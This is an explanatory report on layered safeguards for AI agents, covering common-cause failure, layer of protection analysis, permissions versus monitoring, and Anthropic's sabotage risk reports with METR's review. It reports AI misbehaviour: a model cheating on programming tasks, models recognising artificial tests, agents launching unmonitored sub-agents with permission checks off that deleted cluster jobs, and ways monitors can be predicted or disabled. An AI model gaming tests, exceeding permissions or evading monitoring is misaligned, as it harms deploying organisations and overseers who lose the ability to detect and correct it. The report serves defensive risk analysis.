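According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". If safeguards fail independently, the company can multiply their miss rates, so two safeguards that each miss 10% of harmful actions would together miss 1%. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten layers that each fail in 10% of cases. All ten would fail in one in ten billion cases if they were independent, but in 10% of cases if they always failed together.

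Most real safeguards fall somewhere in between. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, describes the most common way for engineers to estimate the effect, which uses a number called the beta factor. This is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it has in common with the others. If beta is one fifth, each of the two safeguards misses 2% of harmful actions for the shared reason and 8% for reasons of its own. Both miss an action if the shared cause occurs or if they happen to fail separately:

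0.02 + 0.08² = 0.0264, or about 2.6%

That is more than two and a half times the figure for independent safeguards, and about three quarters of it comes from the shared cause. The table shows how various changes would affect the result.

| Change | Harmful actions that all safeguards miss |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.6% |
| Halve each safeguard's separate misses, from 8% to 4% | 2.2% |
| Add a third safeguard with the same shared weakness | 2.1% |
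| Replace one safeguard with an independent one that misses 20% | 2.0% |
| Halve the shared misses, from 2% to 1% | 1.6% |

A safeguard that misses twice as much can thus be the better choice if it fails for different reasons. Dung and Mai recommend that AI safety researchers often apply the same principle, favouring methods with unusual weaknesses over more reliable ones that share the common weaknesses.

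A beta of 20% is high for hardware. Rausand reports that a checklist in the safety standard IEC 61508 gives values of 0.5% to 5% for controllers, and 1% to 10% for sensors and parts such as valves. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, assumes at most 15% for its layers, which would give a joint miss rate of 2.2% in the example.

Different AI models may share weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment with twelve models and 224 programming problems, in which programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than expected by chance. Combining five programs by majority vote achieved less than half the improvement expected if their failures had been independent. Measuring which safeguards fail together is also hard. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes a study of seven defences around one model, in which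 the pair that stood out depended on how the researchers labelled the cases. They concluded that their data could not show which defences fail together.

The beta factor is meant for accidental failures, so 2.6% is too optimistic for a hostile planner. If the planner finds one type of action that both safeguards miss, it can use that type every time, and the joint miss rate for its attacks becomes 100%. Finding and removing shared causes of failure is therefore more useful than estimating beta precisely.

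Rausand suggests looking for features that the layers share, such as design, software, staff, procedures or location. At the invented company, one administrator's password might open both the payment software and the monitor. Zio (2025) cites the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear power plant in the United States as an example of a common cause, and warns that ignoring such dependence can lead engineers to grossly underestimate risk.

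### Layer of protection analysis

Engineers who work with fuel tanks and chemical plants have strict rules about which safeguards they may count. Their method, layer of protection analysis, considers one cause and one consequence at a time. It uses only order-of-magnitude estimates, according to *LOPA*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. If a fuel gauge fails once in ten years and two independent layers each fail one time in ten, the tank will overflow about once in 1,000 years. The company then decides whether it can tolerate that.

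*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, sets three tests for a layer:

- It must be effective, which means that it detects the danger, determines what to do and acts in time.
- It must be independent of the other layers and of whatever started the problem.
- It must be auditable, so that the operator can keep checking that it works.

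An alarm is not effective on its own, because somebody must also respond and shut a valve. If a broken gauge causes the overflow, an alarm connected to the same gauge does not count as a layer. The simplest version of the method applies this rule to people too, and assumes that a worker whose mistake started the problem will not respond correctly to the alarm.

The payment agent's problem starts with the hostile planner, so no safeguard that relies on the planner can count. The table shows the results of applying the tests to several possible safeguards.

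| Safeguard | Does it count as a separate layer against false payments? |
|---|---|
| An instruction to the agent to check bank details | No, because it relies on the planner |
| Approval by a second copy of the same model | No, because both copies may have the same hostile aim |
| A list of approved payees that only staff can edit | Yes, if the payment software enforces it |
| A monitor that emails the finance team | Only if somebody reads the email and can stop the payment in time |
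| A monitor that compares payments with the same payee list | No, because one false entry defeats both |
| A yearly audit | No, because it comes too late to stop the payment |

AIChE also lists access security and management of change among the core attributes of a layer. Access security matters for an agent because a hostile planner, unlike a faulty gauge, may try to alter a safeguard. Management of change matters because a new version of the monitor may miss things that the old one caught.

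The fuel-storage standards allow an alarm that runs through the plant's ordinary control system to count for at most a tenfold reduction in risk. Even that figure would overstate the effect of the AI check in Anthropic's coding agent, which has a miss rate of 11%, or about a ninefold reduction. An earlier version had a miss rate of 17%, or about a sixfold reduction.

Karim and colleagues take a similar approach to agents. They count a safeguard as reducing the risk of an attack only if it lies on the attack's path, so a monitor for outgoing email does not lower their estimate of the risk of false payments. They multiply the benefits of several safeguards only when the safeguards' effects are roughly separate.

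Even experienced engineers find these rules hard to follow. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven studies of British fuel sites in detail. Most used some data that was unsuitable or very uncertain, and some were inconsistent in handling dependence between a layer and the event that starts the accident. Only one tested how much its result would change if an assumption was wrong, and it varied just one number. A company with an AI agent has far less data on failures than a fuel depot does, so it should use the method mainly to reject safeguards that don't meet the rules, and put little trust in the final probability.

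### The case for permissions first

One view is that a company should reduce an agent's authority until useful work begins to suffer, and only then spend money on oversight. Noyan argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have, however well it reasons, whereas an attacker can get past a monitor by finding one wording it misses. An unnecessary permission also gives a hostile planner another way to do harm, while denying a necessary one only delays a task.

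Permissions may also remain more reliable than monitoring as planners become more capable. A monitor has to interpret the planner's actions, which is hard if the planner is much more skilled. Software that assigns permissions only has to interpret the task description, which it can do before the planner starts. Noyan's classifier, a small model that took about fourteen minutes to train, scored 0.881 on a combined measure of wrong grants and wrong denials, where 1 is perfect. The much larger Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.886. These similar scores support the idea that assigning permissions doesn't require a highly capable model, but they don't show that the approach is ready for use, because neither model met Noyan's practical standard for accuracy.

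Noyan's fixed prohibitions also removed some authority when the classifier was not working, which is a reason to keep a backstop even if it seems to do nothing in normal use. But the hypothetical company cannot remove the agent's power to pay 200,000 euros a day, and permission limits alone cannot show whether the agent is paying the right bills.

### The case for oversight first

The opposing view is that a company should give agents the broad access they need to be useful and concentrate on monitoring how they use it. Microsoft's engineers describe an agent that can make hundreds of tool calls during one incident, change its plan between any two of them, and reach the same result through three different tools. Nobody can list in advance exactly what such an agent will need. The agent saves little work if a person must approve every step, and approving only the plan leaves its later actions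 unchecked.

An overseer can consider circumstances that a simple rule ignores, such as whether customers depend on the server that the agent wants to restart. Strict limits can also backfire, as when users of Anthropic's coding agent grew tired of permission requests and turned off the checks.

Microsoft's engineers accept that an agent needs broad access inside its own environment, but they do not put oversight first and prefer fixed rules to a model's judgement wherever possible. They argue that better models will make mistakes rarer without reducing the damage from each one. The incidents of 2026 support their caution. In June, OpenAI received an accurate alarm and let the tests continue. Oversight is also of little use when an act takes seconds and cannot be undone, unless it happens beforehand. The argument for broad access is therefore strongest where harm builds up slowly enough for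 somebody to notice and the company can reverse it.

### Dividing actions by type

A company can combine the two views by choosing safeguards based on how much harm an action could do and whether the action can be undone. This is already common advice. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recommends logging all of an agent's actions and requiring human review of irreversible ones. The table extends the idea to the invented company.

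| Type of action | Example | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Severe and irreversible | Changing a supplier's bank details | Block it or require a person's approval |
| Serious, but possible to stop for a time | Paying an approved supplier | Delay and review it |
| Minor, reversible and frequent | Matching invoices to orders | Log it and audit a sample |

Having staff check only changed bank details and the payments a monitor flags would take much less work than having them approve every payment. Suppose that suppliers change their bank details five times a day and that confirming each change by telephone takes ten minutes. The monitor reviews all 200 of the day's payments and raises two false alarms, which take staff three minutes each to check. Staff would spend just under an hour a day on these checks, compared with ten hours if they approved every payment.

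Delaying payments also reduces the worst-case loss. Suppose the payment software holds each payment for two days, and the company still needs three days to discover a fraud and stop the agent. Only the first day's payments will have left by then, so the maximum loss falls from 900,000 to 300,000 euros. Most suppliers would not notice the delay if their bills are due in 30 days. However, the delay helps only if the reviewer examines payments while the software is holding them. Reviewing bank statements would be too late, because a payment appears there only after the money has gone.

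For the most severe actions, blocking is much more reliable than approval. A block works whatever the planner proposes, while approval depends on a person recognising the danger, which few of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment did. The company should therefore block any action that could ruin the business, if the work can be done without it.

### Where the division fails

The type of action is not always clear from the command. Deleting a file is minor if another copy exists and severe if it was the last copy. The company's software should therefore determine the type from the target and from records the agent cannot edit, because a hostile planner would describe a severe action as minor. If a second agent determines the type, it needs to be independent of the first. Parisel treats any direct communication between two agents as a possible influence in both directions, since even an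 agent that only receives tasks can send back misleading results.

Some actions fit none of the three types. An email to a supplier is usually minor, and the agent may send dozens a day, but nobody can take back a confidential price once the supplier has read it. Approving every email would take too long, and auditing a sample would find most leaks too late or not at all. Delay and review is probably the best compromise, though a leak that the reviewer misses is permanent. Minor actions can also together cause severe harm, so the company needs limits on totals as well as on single actions.

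Harm that takes a long time to notice causes the most trouble, because an action is reversible only while the means of reversing it exist. Suppose the company keeps backups for 30 days and audits its supplier records every three months. If the agent quietly corrupts the records just after an audit, every clean backup will be gone before the next one, and edits that looked reversible when the agent made them will in practice be permanent.

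Slow losses can also exceed the supposed worst case of 900,000 euros, which holds only if somebody notices within three days. Suppose the agent approves invoices that are on average 2% too high. The company loses 4,000 euros a day, but every payment matches its invoice and stays under the cap. If this continues for 12 months, the median duration of fraud by human insiders, the company loses about a million euros over 250 working days.

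The company should therefore compare how long it takes to notice each kind of harm with how long the harm can still be undone. If noticing takes longer, or if nobody knows how long it takes, the company should treat the action as irreversible. Sometimes it can cheaply extend the time for undoing harm, for example by keeping backups for six months where the agent cannot reach them. It can also sometimes cheaply shorten the time to notice harm, for example by having someone check a few suppliers' prices against competitors' quotes each month.

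## How do developers and standards bodies account for the remaining risk?

AI developers use their own agents to write code, run experiments and help train new models, often on systems far more sensitive than an accounts department's. Anthropic has explained how it assesses the remaining risk in a series of reports that began with a pilot in 2025. The reports cover catastrophes rather than misdirected payments, but in both cases it is difficult to judge how much protection several imperfect safeguards provide together.

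### Anthropic's argument in February 2026

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* covers Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model and the one its staff used most. Sabotage here means a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic considered eight routes to such a catastrophe, including hiding flaws in code, poisoning the training data of future models and copying itself to outside computers.

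Anthropic first argued that its training methods were unlikely to produce "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful aims pursued consistently across many situations. Similar earlier models had shown no warning signs in wide use. An older Claude model scored Anthropic's training tasks from 0 to 100 for whether they might encourage a model to seek power, and none of those it managed to score got more than 18. Tests of Opus 4.6 itself found no evidence of such goals.

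Anthropic also argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests. It argued that the model could not do ambitious harm under the existing safeguards because it was too limited at reasoning without leaving a trace and at carrying out long, complex plans.

Access restrictions and monitoring address the remaining risk, mainly that the model misbehaves only in rare situations that the tests missed. Anthropic expected that, without further safeguards, it would not give Opus 4.6 higher security permissions than a single human insider has. It concluded that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible".

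Anthropic first argued that an attack was unlikely, rather than assuming one, and then relied on safeguards to cover the remaining risk. This is a reasonable way to estimate the actual risk, but it makes the rating depend heavily on tests that a hostile model would have reason to pass.

### METR's review

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agreed with the overall rating but not with all the reasoning behind it. The table shows its verdict on the four main claims.

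| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | METR's verdict |
|---|---|
| Its training was unlikely to produce dangerous coherent goals | Mostly agreed |
| Tests found no evidence of such goals | Agreed |
| It was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Uncertain |
| Its limited abilities made ambitious harm very difficult under the safeguards | Agreed |

METR's main doubt was whether the tests could detect a hostile model. It expected models to recognise many of the scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how recognising this affected their behaviour. METR also knew of misconduct that the tests had missed. For example, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks. None of this misconduct was severe, but it suggested that there might be more still undiscovered.

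The other major dispute concerned the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five had first said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, and wanted tests that could show what the model was unable to do.

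METR mostly accepted the comparison with a single human insider, but pointed out that Claude probably has far more places to look for a weakness than any one employee. It recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly 100% of coding-agent use, up from 10%. It also advised using several different models for important reviews, so that one model's blind spot or collusion would matter less.

Anthropic gave METR the full report, including five passages removed from the public version, along with a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though the only change it required was to make one minor point less revealing. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks offer some reassurance about ordinary use, but much less about a model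 that is planning harm and waiting for a better opportunity.

### From "very low" to "low"

The rating stayed at "very low" through several new models. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) put the risk from Claude Mythos Preview at very low, but higher than for earlier models. The June document on Mythos 5 at first gave the risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in its main text, and Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low". On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described the closely related Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk.

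Three weeks later, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its August risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company's reason, "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", which refers to that summer's incidents. Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, the company had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the UK institute's test when it made the change.

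Raising the rating was sensible, since the incidents had shown that agents could misbehave for hours without Anthropic noticing. But Anthropic made the adjustment by judgement, so the final rating does not follow from the written argument, and an outsider cannot calculate how much worse the evidence would have to be for "low" to become "medium".

### Monitoring in the August report

The August argument has a more explicit structure. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic divides the risk into harm from known misalignment, from unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and from unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. It breaks each part down into the chance that the misalignment occurs, the harm expected if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Permissions and monitoring enter the calculation through that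 last fraction.

Anthropic expects that a misaligned model would need many attempts to cause most kinds of harm, that some of these attempts would be monitored, and that staff would catch at least one and respond. The strength of this argument depends on how much of the agents' activity is monitored. The table shows the coverage for most internal users. The monitoring checks in the last three rows use the agent's input as well as its output.

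| Activity | Share monitored |
|---|---|
| Outputs with written reasoning from the most common agent software | All |
| Other outputs with written reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Potentially high-impact tool calls by the most common coding agents | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| All traffic | 0.02%, not consistently |

If each call has an independent 25% chance of review, an agent that makes ten harmful calls has a 94% chance of having at least one reviewed. If the chance of review is 0.2%, even 100 harmful calls give only an 18% chance. The monitor must also recognise the harm in the calls it reviews. A second stage of filtering cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but thezvi notes that in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the real cases. People examine about 50 cases a week.

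Anthropic acknowledges that an agent could in principle predict some of the gaps in the monitoring, and that there are simple ways to disable it. A METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses and found several new ones, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

### The unmonitored agents

The August report also discloses a case with no monitoring. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources, but Anthropic neither logged the employee's AI use nor covered it with automated monitoring. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks turned off, and these were also unmonitored.

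One of them deleted many jobs running on the cluster, which is how staff discovered the agents. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record to check.

Monitoring should have counted for zero in the risk calculation for these agents, because it was absent. An average across all traffic can hide this. Suppose a monitor covers 95% of a company's traffic and catches 90% of the harmful actions in the traffic it covers, but the other 5% comes from agents that hold half of the dangerous permissions. If harm is equally likely from either half of those permissions, the monitor catches only 45% of it. Developers should therefore measure coverage by what the agents could damage rather than how much traffic they produce.

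The missing record also weakens Anthropic's argument that its models have no hidden hostile goals. Anthropic treats the lack of warning signs as evidence for this, but if nobody monitors an agent, its warning signs will go unnoticed unless it breaks something.

Permission checks and monitoring were both missing in the same place, although an argument based on layers depends on one covering for the other. In a separate disclosed case, a single setting on traffic from outside contractors disabled both blocking and recording for nearly a year. It turned off the filters that block dangerous biological requests and stopped the system from recording which requests they would have flagged. Anthropic later raised its February rating for one category of biological and chemical risk from "very low" to "low".

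Anthropic says new controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their permission checks. At the time of the August report, its monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. Anthropic later reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models, and that it was building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

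For its commercial products, Anthropic prioritizes limiting what an agent can access. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the company's engineers have put the most effort into limits such as sandboxes and network restrictions, and that many of the most surprising failures have also occurred there.

### What other developers publish

OpenAI and Google also publish safety frameworks, which set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and they release test results with new models. These documents mostly cover one model at a time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) instead assesses the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its staff use. It also distinguishes between how much risk Anthropic adds to the risk from other developers and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices.

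Outside assessment makes it easier to compare developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from agents used inside those companies. Anthropic's August report had no comparable external review when it appeared. A trust that helps govern the company could have requested one but had not.

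### Standards and legal duties

A company that buys an agent needs to know what permissions to grant and what oversight to provide. A developer's overall rating is of little help with these decisions, and most of the available guidance on them is advisory.

OWASP, a software security non-profit, published a list of the ten main risks of agentic applications in December 2025. Three are close to the concern about insider threats: misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privilege, and "rogue agents", which depart from their intended function or authorised scope. OWASP recommends "least agency", which extends least privilege by also limiting an agent's autonomy to what its task needs. No law requires anyone to follow the list, but a customer can require it in a contract.

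In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requested public comments on securing AI agents. It asked about planted instructions and about models that pursue the wrong objectives without any hostile input, which are close to adversarial planners. The following month, NIST proposed a project on how to identify agents and authorise their actions. Neither the request nor the proposal imposes duties. NIST's older catalogue of security controls already includes least privilege and separation of duties. Federal agencies must apply the catalogue to their information systems, but for most private companies it is advice.

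In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models against attack and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers that do not sign it must still meet the Act's requirements.

The Code comes closest to treating a model as an insider. Developers who sign it agree to protect their models against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by the models themselves, partly by running models in sandboxes. They also agree to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days of learning of it. But these provisions mainly protect the developer's models and the public from large-scale harm, and they don't cover whether the invented company's agent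 should be able to edit bank details.

### Risk assigned to each layer

None of these documents quantifies how much each layer of control reduces the risk. Anthropic comes closest. In its February report, it listed the factors that reduce the risk along each of the eight routes and estimated each factor's strength. Its August formula includes the fraction of harm that safeguards fail to prevent, but Anthropic describes the result in words such as "likely to be mitigated", so a reader cannot tell how far the rating would rise if monitoring coverage fell by half.

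The EU Code requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk, based mainly on what a model can do. These levels help signatories decide when a model needs stronger protection, but not how much of that protection should come from permission limits and how much from oversight. OWASP's list ranks types of risk and suggests safeguards for each, but does not estimate how much each safeguard reduces the risk.

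Developers could publish useful figures without estimating the chance that a model is hostile. For instance, they could report what share of agents with access to sensitive systems is monitored, how many planted test cases the monitors catch, and how long staff take to stop an agent after an alarm. Anthropic's sampling rates are a start, but the case of the unmonitored agents showed that measuring traffic is not enough.

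### Who bears the loss

When safeguards fail, the organisation that deployed the agent usually pays first. If the invented company's agent sends 300,000 euros to a dishonest supplier, the company still owes its other suppliers. It can try to recover the money from the recipient or claim on its insurance. It may also have a claim against the agent's developer, but software contracts often limit such claims to roughly what the customer paid for the service. If that limit were 20,000 euros, the company would lose at least 280,000 euros unless it recovered money elsewhere.

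The company may also owe money to people its agent misleads. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for wrong information its website chatbot gave about fares, and rejected the argument that the airline was not responsible for what the chatbot said. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, explicitly cover software. People can claim under them for injury, damaged property and lost data, but a business cannot claim for money it loses through its own agent.

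Outsiders never agreed to the developer's terms. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI isolated its test agents, yet it had to deal with the break-in. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The allegation has not been proved. If the case goes to judgment, the court may have to consider what a careful developer would have done, and how OpenAI handled the accurate alarm in June could matter as much as the flaws in its sandbox.
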